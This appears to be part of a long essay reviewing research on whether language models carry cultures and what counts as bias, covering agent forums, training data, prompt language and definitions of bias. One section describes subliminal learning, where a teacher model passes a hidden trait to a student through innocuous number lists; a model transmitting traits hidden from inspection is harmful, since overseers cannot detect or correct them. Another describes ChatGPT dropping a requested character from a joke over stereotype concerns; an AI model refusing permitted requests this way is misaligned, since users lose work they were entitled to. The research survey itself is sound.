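The drift in models means something similar. If chains that start from very different texts all end up equally mild, the last model in the chain didn't learn mildness from the first. The models had that tendency from the beginning, probably from post-training that discourages toxic language. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a common disposition than of transmission. If the chain passed a property down, differences between the starting texts would survive to the end. The chain also provides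 no correction, because a model gets no feedback from the one that reads its version.

### Cats in the numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported another kind of transmission, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. Researchers prompt one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Its output never mentions cats. When the researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, only on these lists, it sometimes acquires the same obsession. When asked for its favourite animal, it may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

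Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model, but not when the teacher and student came from different base models. The numbers affect a student whose parameters started out like the teacher's, because training it to reproduce the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher in other respects. They therefore don't contain a message about cats that any reader could learn to decode.

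*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. If so, models trained in other ways may not pass on traits this way. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation on the GPT models.

The cat obsession is a copied trait and literally meets Aunger's condition, since the student got it from another model and not from its own experience. But learning a culture usually involves some understanding of what one is learning, and nobody who reads these lists of numbers would find anything about cats in them. A child who picks up a grandmother's dislike of cats has seen her chase one out of the kitchen, and can ask why or decide that she is being unfair. The transfer between models is closer to heredity, because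 it works only between related models. It also leaves no room for correction, since nobody looking at the numbers would notice anything to correct.

### A forum for agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like website launched in early 2026, offers a less controlled test. Its accounts belong to AI agents, which write posts and comment and vote on one another's. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents across many topic-based forums.

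The strongest evidence for a shared practice comes from *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which followed 148,000 of these agents for a month. It found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted norms specific to their communities and enforced those norms on others. The naming game, the retelling chains and the number lists all lacked enforcement. If agents do hold one another to a local standard, they meet D'Andrade's condition as well as Aunger's.

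Other researchers doubt that the activity is social in the ordinary sense. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) notes that the site's network has the "small-world" structure of human networks, in which a few steps connect almost any two members. But this structure can also arise in non-social systems, so it is weak evidence of social life. The paper suggests that Moltbook may be mostly a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online, which looks like social media but lacks sustained exchange, or that agents may socialise in ways very different from human conversation.

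Enforcement could be part of the same imitation. Language models train on many online forum posts, in which people often tell each other that a post is off topic or in the wrong place. A model that continues a forum thread will sometimes produce such a complaint because one is likely to come next. Convergence can also have a simple cause. An agent that reads a forum's recent posts before writing will tend to produce a similar post, even if it retains nothing from them afterward. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of the site did not trace the patterns they found to the design of the agents, which researchers would need to do to rule out these explanations.

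People also have more influence on the site than its description suggests. They set up the agents and can tell them what to write about, so a norm may begin with an owner's instructions. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz about an exposed database with millions of the site's access keys. The report's title calls Moltbook a network that "any human can control". So an outsider reading a rebuke on the site can't be sure an agent came up with it.

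Despite these doubts, agents may still be capable of sharing a practice and correcting one another when they depart from it. Suppose the agents in one forum begin every post with a one-line summary. A newcomer leaves it out and another agent complains. The newcomer includes a summary the next day, and a week later it complains when another agent forgets. No agent's owner asked for this, and neighbouring forums have no such rule. The newcomer would have learned the norm from others, followed it and helped to enforce it.

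An agent could do all this without any change to its model's parameters, as long as it could keep notes or read old threads. The practice would then exist in the notes, the threads and the agents' interactions. Another agent running on the same model that had never visited the forum would have no information about it. Even a real culture among agents might therefore belong to the forum rather than to the trained model its members run on.

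## Whose culture does a model express?

A model gives some answers more readily than others, even before agents running on it start to influence one another. These leanings may come from the people who wrote the training text, the people who made the post-training data, or the country where the developer works. They may also depend on the language of the prompt. Some researchers think the leanings belong to no human group, and that models have a culture of their own.

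A Chinese model and an American one differ in their training text, their raters and the laws their makers have to obey, so a difference in their answers could come from any of these. Experiments that train the same model several times and change only one factor give better evidence of the cause.

### The writers of the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), ran an experiment on news that the Chinese state scripts or selects. They first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text, for documents that share distinctive phrases with such news. About 3.1 million documents matched. That is 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

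They then continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an older model from Meta, on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. If the training had no effect, the figure would be 50%. Its answers in other languages shifted too, most of all in languages with writing systems similar to Chinese.

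This is good evidence that the writers of a text can change what a model expresses. But the researchers added the news at the end of training, which probably gave it more influence than if it had been scattered through ordinary training data. The evidence on commercial models is less direct. They completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, so they had evidently trained on some of it. Nine people compared commercial models' Chinese and English answers to questions about China's leaders and institutions, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of cases. State media could explain this difference, but so could other Chinese text or later training.

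The writers in this case are a small group of officials and editors. A training collection gives most weight to whoever publishes most on a subject, so it isn't a sample of a population. A model's Chinese text about the Communist Party may therefore resemble the party's press more than Chinese families' conversations over dinner. The same may be true elsewhere. Across 37 countries, Waight and colleagues found that models' answers in a country's main language were more favourable to its government if its media were less free. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the experiment.

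### The makers of post-training data

Pretraining text contains many conflicting views, so later training can make a large difference to which of them a model expresses. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four small models through post-training, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities and calculated

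drift = average probability after training − average probability before training.

For example, if neutral answers on immigration rise from 0.40 to 0.78, the drift is 0.38.

WildChat and Alpaca are two popular public datasets for supervised fine-tuning. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, while Alpaca consists of model-generated instructions and answers. Among examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Models trained on these datasets shifted toward these stances. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its neutral answers on immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca raised its neutral answers by only 0.01 and its supportive ones by 0.15.

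Preference optimization with two common datasets changed the models' answers much less. In the results reported for one of these datasets, which cover three topics and three training algorithms, supportive answers rose by 0.11 or less in six of the nine cases. The largest rise was 0.27, for climate change. The changes were probably small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same side and differ in length or tone. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of answers that took opposite sides on 9,453 prompts. When they always marked the supportive answer as better, direct preference optimization produced a drift of 0.53 towards supporting immigration, but proximal policy optimization produced none, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version.

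The makers of fine-tuning data thus have a strong influence, but it may have little to do with their own views. Nobody compiled WildChat or Alpaca to teach an opinion on immigration. WildChat pairs users' questions with answers from GPT-3.5, which tend to be neutral on contested topics. A model trained on those answers learns this neutrality, which came from OpenAI's training of GPT-3.5. The study compares only later stages of training, so it doesn't show how much pretraining contributes.

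Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions more closely. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers, with the groups defined by party, education or religion. From these they made 11 sets of training data, in which between 0% and 100% of the examples gave the first group's answer. They trained three base models by five routes, all starting with supervised fine-tuning and some adding one or two further methods. They then counted how often a model's answer matched each group's:

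agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2).

Suppose 70% of the training examples give the Democrats' answer, and the trained model gives it 82% of the time. The model has amplified the imbalance by 12 points. On questions that the training data covered in different wording, the average amplification was between 5.5 and 14.2 points, depending on the model and the pair of groups. A minority view in the data therefore tends to become even less common in the model's answers. On questions the data didn't cover, the models' answers still moved towards the larger group's, but usually by less than that group's share of the examples. Training models to reason before answering reduced the amplification.

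Some methods remove a model's leaning more easily than others. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data brought Liu and colleagues' models back to an even split, however strong the leaning was. Direct preference optimization on balanced data left most of the leaning in place. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning data usually matter more than preference data.

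A model can also pick up a leaning when its makers don't train it on opinions. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 ordinary questions, such as arithmetic word problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models came to lean the same way as their teachers, even on survey questions that the teachers' training hadn't covered. The teachers were Llama models and some of the students belonged to other families, whereas in the experiment with the cat-obsessed teacher, traits passed only between models with the same base. The people behind a student's leaning would be hard to find, since they had answered a survey two models earlier.

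### A fondness for Japan

A model can also come to favour a country that had no special part in making it. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions about food, beliefs, politics and other subjects, and translated them into 24 languages, for a total of 31,680. The questions, such as "What values shape family life?", don't name a place, so the researchers told the model to choose one. Another model then extracted the countries from the answers.

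Most answers were about places where people speak the language of the question. Countries where that language is official received 43% to 78% of references, depending on the model. Among other countries, five of the eight models mentioned Japan most often, two mentioned the United States most often, and one mentioned the two equally often. The 10,560 answers to English questions mentioned Japan 2,893 times and China 367 times. Qwen, a Chinese model, mentioned Japan 1,861 times and the United States 483 times when the question was in neither country's language.

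Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also looked for when in training this concentration appears. They used OLMo models, whose developer releases versions from different stages of training, and asked the questions in English. They measured how evenly the mentions were spread on a scale from 0 (all go to one country) to 1 (every country gets the same number).

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final assistant |
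|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the mentions less evenly spread across countries, mainly by adding references to Japan and the United States, and later training only partly reversed this. The fine-tuned models named more countries than the base models, but they repeated the most common ones more often. Among eight other models from four companies, mentions were also less even in the finished assistant than in the base model, except for Google's gemma-2-9b. The comparison is rough because base models don't reliably follow an instruction to choose a place.

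These results show which places a model names, so they don't show that it has Japanese values. Choosing Japan as the obvious example of a culture seems more like what an outsider who finds the country interesting would do. The answers might contain a foreigner's clichés about Japan. Fine-tuning is again the most likely source, but the study doesn't identify which examples produced this tendency or who wrote them.

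### The developer's country

If models reflected their makers' countries, Chinese and American models should disagree most about China. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the model-testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked more than twenty models hundreds of politically sensitive questions. He scored the answers from −1 to 1, giving high scores to those that agreed with official positions, presented the Chinese government favourably or supported government authority.

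The six models with the highest scores are all Chinese, so the developer's country matters, but it doesn't determine the order. A South Korean model scores higher than four Chinese ones, and the Chinese MiMo V2.6 Pro scores lower than three American models. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes". Some models from other countries, including OpenAI's latest image model, used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted this, so the wording probably came from the training data.

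Even when a Chinese model repeats official positions, those positions may not be part of a Chinese culture. Companies in China have to follow rules on political content, and a company can obey a regulator without anyone there treating the regulator's opinions as normal. Culture in the ordinary sense also includes much that no government prescribes, such as how to refuse a second helping or speak to an older colleague.

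The evidence on less political matters is mixed. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, found that older versions of ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot largely reflected the norms and ways of thinking of their home cultures. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes a study in which models from Arabic-speaking countries often favoured figures associated with free-market economics but differed from Western models on social issues. In Nguyen and Ahmad's survey, however, the Chinese models leaned towards self-expression, as the Western ones did. A developer's country may affect a model's answers about politics more than its answers about trust, religion or family.

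### The language of the prompt

The same model may also express different cultures in different languages. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) tested this in Chinese and English with questionnaires from cultural psychology. Earlier research had found that Chinese participants tend to see themselves as more "interdependent" than Americans do, giving more weight to relationships and harmony, and to think more "holistically". If a colleague makes a mistake, for example, a holistic thinker considers the workload and the instructions, whereas an analytic thinker looks for a fault in the colleague.

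The researchers collected 100 answers per language for each measure from OpenAI's GPT, and repeated the study with Baidu's ERNIE. Both models gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese than in English. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), an account from Lu's university, the difference also affected practical advice. A model was more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about the family's future than one about the customer's own when prompted in Chinese. Telling the model to answer as a Chinese person shifted its English answers in the same direction.

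*The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) objected that two models and 4 to 12 items per task were too few to support such a general claim. Asking the same question a hundred times gives a more precise average for that question but doesn't show whether other questions would produce the same result. Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of four main tests and gave them to eight models. Language had no overall effect in any test.

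Sun and Wang's results leave more room for an effect than this suggests. Seven of the 32 combinations of model and test showed a statistically significant difference between languages, when chance would produce one or two. But no model showed a difference in more than two tests, so there was no consistent cultural style. Their method also differed from the original in ways that could hide an effect. They required models to give reasons and set the temperature to zero. In one test, they told models to answer as an average Chinese person, which Lu and colleagues had found makes English answers more like Chinese ones. Sun and Wang also had to write their own items because the original researchers hadn't released theirs. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined to publish their reply.

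Language has a clearer effect on political answers and on the places models name. In Ozerov's comparison, most Chinese and American models were more favourable to China when he asked in Simplified Chinese, the mainland's script, than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Answers in Traditional Chinese, used mainly in Hong Kong and Taiwan, were slightly less favourable than in Simplified Chinese. The same sentence can be written in either script, so the difference seems to depend on which readers and writers the script suggests.

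Ozerov suspected that models use language as a clue to who is asking. To test this, he told them they were working for a company in a particular country. Some answered the same questions more favourably to China if the company was on the Chinese mainland than if it was in the United States. A model that adjusts to its audience in this way resembles a diplomat more than a person brought up in two cultures. The adjustment is still a disposition, because nobody asks for it, but it doesn't show which views the model would express if it had no clue about the reader.

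A model that is fluent in a language doesn't necessarily express its speakers' values. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared models' answers with World Values Survey results for speakers of Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Across three families of models, it found no consistent relationship between a model's ability in a language and how closely its answers matched those of a population that speaks it. Several cultures can also share one language. A model answering in Portuguese may be writing for someone in Lisbon, São Paulo or Maputo, so the language alone can't determine which culture's manners are appropriate.

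### When neither origin nor language fits

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied both the developer's country and the language of the prompt. They gave eight tasks to an American system (GPT-4o, with DALL-E 3 for drawing) and a Chinese one (ERNIE 4.5, with iRAG-1.0), in both English and Chinese. They ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 3,200 results. They chose tasks on which psychologists had already found differences between East Asians and North Americans. In one, the model picks which two of a seagull, the sky and a dog go together. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, where it flies, while Americans more often pair it with the dog, another animal.

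If models take on the culture of their makers, the Chinese system should resemble East Asian participants more closely than the American one does. If the language of the prompt activates a culture, Chinese prompts should make both systems more like East Asian participants. The table shows average results for five measures.

| Measure | East Asians compared with Americans | American system | Chinese system | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
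|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a drawn landscape | More | 11.53 | 8.10 | 8.91 | 10.71 |
| Objects in a description of a scene | More | 8.66 | 12.31 | 10.90 | 10.06 |
| Preference for pairs such as seagull and sky | Stronger | 8.10 | 6.04 | 7.04 | 7.10 |
| Blaming the group for a worker's lateness | More | 2.81 | 3.17 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Wish to feel excited or enthusiastic | Weaker | 4.00 | 4.65 | 4.52 | 4.12 |

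Only the answers about lateness fit both expectations. The American system drew more objects, as East Asians do, but described fewer, as Americans do. Across the researchers' 18 comparisons, the difference between the two systems matched the human pattern in seven cases, contradicted it in nine and was absent in two. The difference between prompt languages matched the pattern in eight cases, contradicted it in seven and was absent in three.

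The models also rated how often they would ideally like to feel various emotions. With English prompts, the Chinese system gave calm, peaceful feelings the top rating of 5 in all 100 runs. It also rated excitement highly, whereas people usually favour one kind of feeling over the other. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a "service persona", a relentlessly positive manner that developers train into assistants and that hides any underlying cultural differences.

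They conclude that a model has neither its makers' culture nor the culture of the language it is using. They propose calling what it does have "machine culture", meaning regularities in the model's own behaviour, not culture that machines help to spread among people. They explicitly deny that these regularities are internal beliefs, values or stable ways of thinking.

*Cultura Ignota* (2026), a conference paper, makes a similar claim with a simpler method. Since the 1950s, social scientists have asked people to rate words on three scales: how good or bad something is, how powerful or weak, and how lively or still. People from different cultures rate the same word differently. The researchers compared ratings from ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini with human ratings from North America, Asia, Africa and Europe, and found that the models' ratings were unlike those of any human culture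 in the comparison. The paper's subtitle describes models as performing "alien cultures".

### From nobody's culture to its own

A model's failure to match any known culture is weak evidence that it has a new one, because a mixture of existing cultures can also fail to match any of them. Suppose people in one country rate "boss" as good and powerful, people in another rate it as bad and powerful, and a model trained on text from both rates it as neutral and powerful. The model's rating matches neither country's, but it comes entirely from the two. A mixture can become a culture, as the languages and customs of port cities show, but only once people learn it from one another and come to treat it as normal.

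The models' ratings could also differ from everyone's if the models used a narrower range of the scales than people do, even if they ranked the words in a familiar order. Some of the distance may also reflect change over time. The human ratings in *Cultura Ignota* date from 1980 to 2015 and the models' ratings from 2026, and people today might rate words such as "virus" or "stranger" differently than people did then. A new survey of people, using the same words, would show how much of the gap remains.

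Random variation between runs can't explain the gaps Hu and colleagues found between the two systems, because repeated runs under the same conditions gave fairly similar results and many of the gaps were very large. The particular wording of the tasks might explain them.

A more serious problem is that the study tested only one system from each country. Two products can differ for many reasons unrelated to national culture. DALL-E 3 may draw more crowded landscapes than iRAG-1.0 because its developers preferred detailed pictures, and ERNIE may describe more objects because it writes longer answers. Two American systems might differ just as much. The study is good evidence that a product's country isn't enough to predict its behaviour on these tasks, but it can't show that models in general share a culture of their own.

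If the service persona is the right explanation, it came from developers and raters, who decided that an assistant should be cheerful, much as a hotel chain trains its receptionists to smile. Nobody in the receptionists' home towns smiles like that, but we wouldn't conclude that the smiles come from an alien culture. Hu and colleagues didn't compare the systems before and after post-training, so their account of the persona's origin is a hypothesis. Giving the same tasks to base models would help test it, though base models are harder to question.

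Some ethnographers who study organisations defend the idea of "AI cultures" by arguing that a model's cultural orientation goes beyond what its producers intended. They think researchers should study it through fieldwork, as anthropologists study an unfamiliar group. They are right that developers don't intend everything their models express, but an unintended leaning can still come from identifiable people. Nobody intended training on WildChat to produce neutrality on immigration, yet Bhatia and colleagues could trace the neutrality to that dataset. Fieldwork can also show how an office comes to rely on a chatbot and adapt to the way it responds, but the culture that develops there would belong to the staff as well as the model.

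Whether a model has a culture of its own depends on how "culture" is defined. If the word covers any regularity that nobody planned, it also applies to a spelling checker that keeps changing "grey" to "gray". A stricter definition requires members of a group to learn the culture from one another. Models don't meet that definition just by giving answers that no human population gives, even if models from different companies agree on them, because the agreement could come from shared training data.

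## If every model carries a culture, what counts as bias?

People who call a leaning in a model a bias usually mean that it is a fault the developer should remove. But a model trained on human writing will lean one way or another on almost everything. If "bias" meant any leaning, every model would be biased, so to work as a criticism the word must refer to only some leanings.

### Departures from a standard

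Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be a statistical fact, such as the true average of a population, a moral norm or a law. The standard depends on which population, norm or ideal the critic has in mind, so the same behaviour can meet one standard and depart from another. For example, a self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh, where drivers often let the first oncoming car turn left as the light changes, may learn that custom. Its driving could then be unbiased by Pittsburgh's standard but biased by the standard of the United States as a whole.

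Developers sometimes have to violate one standard to meet another. A program that allocates healthcare affects people's future health, so its developers may not want it to preserve an unjust situation. They could train it on data that show the distribution they want instead of the real one, which would deliberately make it statistically biased. Danks and London conclude that calling an algorithm biased is uninformative without naming the standard.

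The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, also treats bias as a departure from a standard, but requires the departure to be systematic. He distinguishes a pejorative sense of the word, which applies to a referee who favours one team, from a harmless sense, which applies to a coin that lands heads too often. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, a review of the book, offers a counterexample. A basketball referee misjudges one kind of collision and always penalises the attacking player, whichever team that player is on. The mistakes are systematic, but most of us would call the referee incompetent, not biased. Kelly had considered similar cases, such as someone who repeats the same error in long division, and replied that he wanted to capture the theoretically important idea behind the word, even if his account departed from ordinary usage at the margins. Berker (2025), in *Comments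 on Kelly*, argues against positing a harmless sense at all.

An incompetent referee isn't biased if his mistakes don't favour either side. Similarly, a model that overestimates everyone's age by five years is merely inaccurate, but one that does so only for women is biased in the sense most people care about. The reviewer adds that being unbiased means treating relevantly similar cases alike. Much of the argument about bias in models is over which similarities are relevant.

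Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) uses "bias" only for systems that discriminate both systematically and unfairly, and it classifies biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers' attitudes. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. Emergent bias appears only in use, when circumstances differ from what the designers expected. One of the paper's examples is the program that matches new American doctors with hospitals. It dated from the 1950s, when few doctors were married to each other, and it put couples at a disadvantage once more women entered medicine.

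In a language model, prejudice in the training text is a preexisting bias, and distortion from always choosing the most probable word is a technical bias. A letter-writing assistant designed for American offices could produce emergent bias if Japanese offices adopted it. Knowing the origin of a bias helps to identify who could correct it, but doesn't show how serious it is.

### Nurses and women

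The association between "nurse" and "woman", which word embeddings pick up from ordinary text, gets a different verdict from each standard. Data USA's *Registered nurses* puts the share of women among American registered nurses at 87.8% in 2024, so the association is accurate about employment. But even accuracy can mean two things. Suppose a program translates sentences about individual American nurses from Turkish, and has to choose between "he" and "she" without any other clue. If it always writes "she", it is wrong 12.2% of the time, which is the lowest error rate it can achieve. However, every nurse in its translations is then a woman, although about 431,000 of the real ones are men. If it writes "she" at random 87.8% of the time, the proportions come out right, but it makes more mistakes about individuals:

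error rate = 2 × 0.878 × 0.122 ≈ 21.4%.

The program can match the most people or match the population, but not both.

Faithfulness to usage is a separate standard from accuracy about the world. In the embedding study by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, which included nurses, usage closely matched employment, but the two could diverge. English speakers say "male nurse" far more often than "female nurse", and they might go on doing so for decades after half of all nurses were men. An embedding that still associated nursing with women would then reflect the language accurately but misrepresent who works as a nurse.

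In hiring, neither kind of accuracy is a defence. In 1982 the United States Supreme Court ruled that a state university in Mississippi could not refuse Joe Hogan admission to its nursing school for being a man. Nobody disputed that most nurses were women. The Court's majority thought that excluding men helped preserve the idea of nursing as women's work, so matching a common association counted against the policy.

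The moral standard usually agrees with the legal one here, since gender doesn't normally affect how well someone does a job. Danks and London describe a harder case, in which gender is correlated with a trait that an employer may legitimately consider but can't easily measure, such as how long an applicant will stay. They leave open whether a program may use gender as a stand-in for that trait. One objection is that a man who would have stayed for thirty years loses the job because other men left sooner.

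A screening program can wrongly mark down male applicants even if it has no rule about gender. If it scores applications by how closely they resemble those of past nurses, a man's name or his years in a boys' football team may lower his score. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues more generally that morally important bias can result from statistical bias, and disputes the idea that algorithms themselves can't be biased.

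### Learning the language with its prejudices

Some researchers think a model can't avoid learning a culture's prejudices along with the meanings of its words. In machine learning, "bias" can mean prior information, which any learner needs. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued that such prejudices differ from a model's other associations only in the harm they do. Recognising harm takes knowledge of a society and its ethical problems, so no purely algorithmic filter can remove the prejudice and keep the meaning.

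The argument depends on a broad idea of meaning. Bryson (2016), one of the researchers, holds that a word's meaning is just how people use it, which includes even gut reactions. After Daumé objected to the phrase "bias is meaning", Bryson conceded in the comments on Princeton CITP's post that this might go too far as a claim about all bias. By the time the study came out in 2017, Caliskan and colleagues had dropped "necessarily" from its title.

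Even on a narrower idea of meaning, a model needs to know about prejudices. A patient might thank a man for being such a good doctor and ask the woman beside him to fetch some water, when the man is a nurse and the woman is a surgeon. A model without the usual associations couldn't explain why she is annoyed or he is embarrassed. It would be no better with jokes, insults, condolences or most novels, and a model with no cultural content would be of little use for anything people write about.

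Acting on a prejudice is different from having learned it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues imagine a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are. Because European-American names are closer to pleasant words than African-American names are, a review would score lower if its actors had African-American names. The association contributes nothing to understanding the review. Leaving out the names would help, though the researchers warn that other words can act as proxies for them. They also cite evidence that people's scores on the Implicit Association Test didn't predict how well they cooperated with others in a laboratory. Although the argument shows that prejudice is hard to remove from what a model learns, it doesn't justify letting that prejudice affect the model's output.

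### Can the calculation be neutral?

The procedure that learns from the text may not be neutral either. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that even a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives could not build an algorithm free of values, at least if the algorithm makes decisions about real people.

Johnson begins with the fact that any set of data is compatible with many conclusions. Facts about past applicants can't by themselves determine what to predict about the next one, so every learning method needs further assumptions, such as a preference for simple patterns. Defenders of value-free science accept this but want to admit only assumptions that help in finding the truth. Johnson argues that nobody can separate these assumptions from social values. One of her examples is a sleeping drug whose trials didn't account for differences between men's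 and women's metabolism. Treating the male body as the standard case made the trials simpler, and women took doses that were too high as a result.

Her other main argument concerns the cost of mistakes. A program that recognises human shapes may control an office light or the brakes of a car. In the simplest version of the decision, the program should treat a shape as a person if

probability of a person > *F* / (*F* + *M*),

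where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* is the cost of missing someone. If the two costs are equal, as they might be for the light, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a person is 999 times worse, it drops to 0.001. The data can supply the probability, but people have to decide how bad each mistake is.

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks that some of Johnson's reasoning is too quick. Textbooks give good reasons for preferring one learning method to another based on accuracy, not politics, and we overlook these reasons if we draw the general lesson that values are everywhere. He still agrees that applying them always requires some judgements of other kinds.

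The part of Johnson's conclusion that both accept refutes a common defence of algorithms, that their results must be fair because the mathematics is neutral. In a 2018 survey she cites, 40% of respondents thought computer programs could make decisions without human bias. But a system can depend on values without being biased against anyone. For example, a smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast reflects its makers' view that a false alarm is better than a missed fire.

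### What is harmful, and to whom?

Calling a model biased is therefore useful only if it means more than that the model contains values or cultural associations. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) examined 146 papers on bias in language software to see what the word meant in each. The researchers included Daumé, who had questioned the claim that bias is meaning. They compared each paper's stated motivations with the concerns that its measure or remedy addressed. Many papers fall into more than one row.

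| Concern | Papers that gave it as a motivation | Papers whose method addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation of jobs, credit or other resources | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other unfavourable representation or unequal performance | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

The first row has the largest gap. Papers on embeddings often mentioned software that sorts job applications but measured only distances between words. Losing out on a job was a reason to care about those distances, but nobody had checked whether the distances led to that outcome.

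Papers also used the term "racial bias" for different problems. Some applied it to models that placed African-American names close to unpleasant words, and others to programs for detecting offensive language that gave higher scores to posts in African-American English. The first problem concerns how text portrays people, while the second affects people who are trying to speak, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

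Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. In the nurse example, a hospital's screening program may deny a qualified man a job because it counts his sex against him, which is an allocational harm. A picture generator that draws every nurse as a woman and every surgeon as a man may teach children that some work is not for them. This is a representational harm, even though nobody loses a job. Blodgett and colleagues insist that representational harms matter in their own right, because language helps to keep some groups below others even when no particular decision depends on it.

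These statements don't end the disagreement. Someone may doubt that pictures have much effect on children's plans, but that claim is definite enough that evidence could count for or against it.

### Stereotypes and guardrails

The applied linguist Rodney Jones (2024), in *Culture machines*, argues that language models will always tend towards stereotypes, however diverse their training text, because they produce the most predictable version of a culture and stereotypes dominate what people write. He asked ChatGPT to describe New York's birds in the voice of an African American birdwatcher. The answer began "Yo, check it out!" and compared the peregrine falcon to Jay-Z and the robin to Aretha Franklin. Jones thought it sounded like a white man doing an impression. He contrasts the answer with Christian Cooper, an African American birdwatcher, author and former president of Harvard's ornithological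 club.

Jones then asked for a joke that included an African American birdwatcher. ChatGPT warned him about stereotypes and told a joke about a bird that brings a pencil to a party, without including the birdwatcher. Developers add guardrails to stop a model from producing offensive text, and here the safest course was to leave the character out. Jones objects to the implication that nobody can mention a Black birdwatcher without giving offence. He also points out that race can matter a great deal in birdwatching. A white woman once threatened to call the police on Cooper while he was watching birds in Central Park.

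Blodgett and colleagues define representational harm to include demeaning a group and failing to recognise that it exists, so both answers do representational harm by their definition. A developer who counted only offensive answers would record the second as an improvement on the first.

The translation program shows how a method that picks the likeliest option can produce output that represents only the majority. But Jones's "always" is too strong, because post-training can reward less predictable answers, and a model can draw on Cooper's own writing if the prompt or the training leads it there. Jones's examples are also single conversations with products that are now old. Better evidence comes from a 2023 experiment he cites, in which Arsenii Alenichev and colleagues asked the image generator Midjourney for Black African doctors treating suffering white children. It kept producing the stereotype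 of white doctors and Black children despite the explicit instruction.

### If every standard is cultural

The draft of the embedding study by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues identifies prejudice by its harmful consequences. Narayanan, one of those colleagues, described prejudices in a post for Princeton CITP as biases that society considers unacceptable. The two definitions agree as long as a society disapproves of whatever harms people. But in a town where everyone believed that men make bad nurses, rejecting Joe Hogan would be harmful yet socially acceptable, so it would count as prejudice only under the first definition.

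A relativist generalises from this town, arguing that every standard people use to criticise a model comes from some culture, so a charge of bias is only one culture's complaint about another. Philosophers of science had a similar dispute after Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists can judge a method only by the standards of their own tradition. He later responded to the charge of relativism by proposing some standards for all of science, including accuracy and simplicity.

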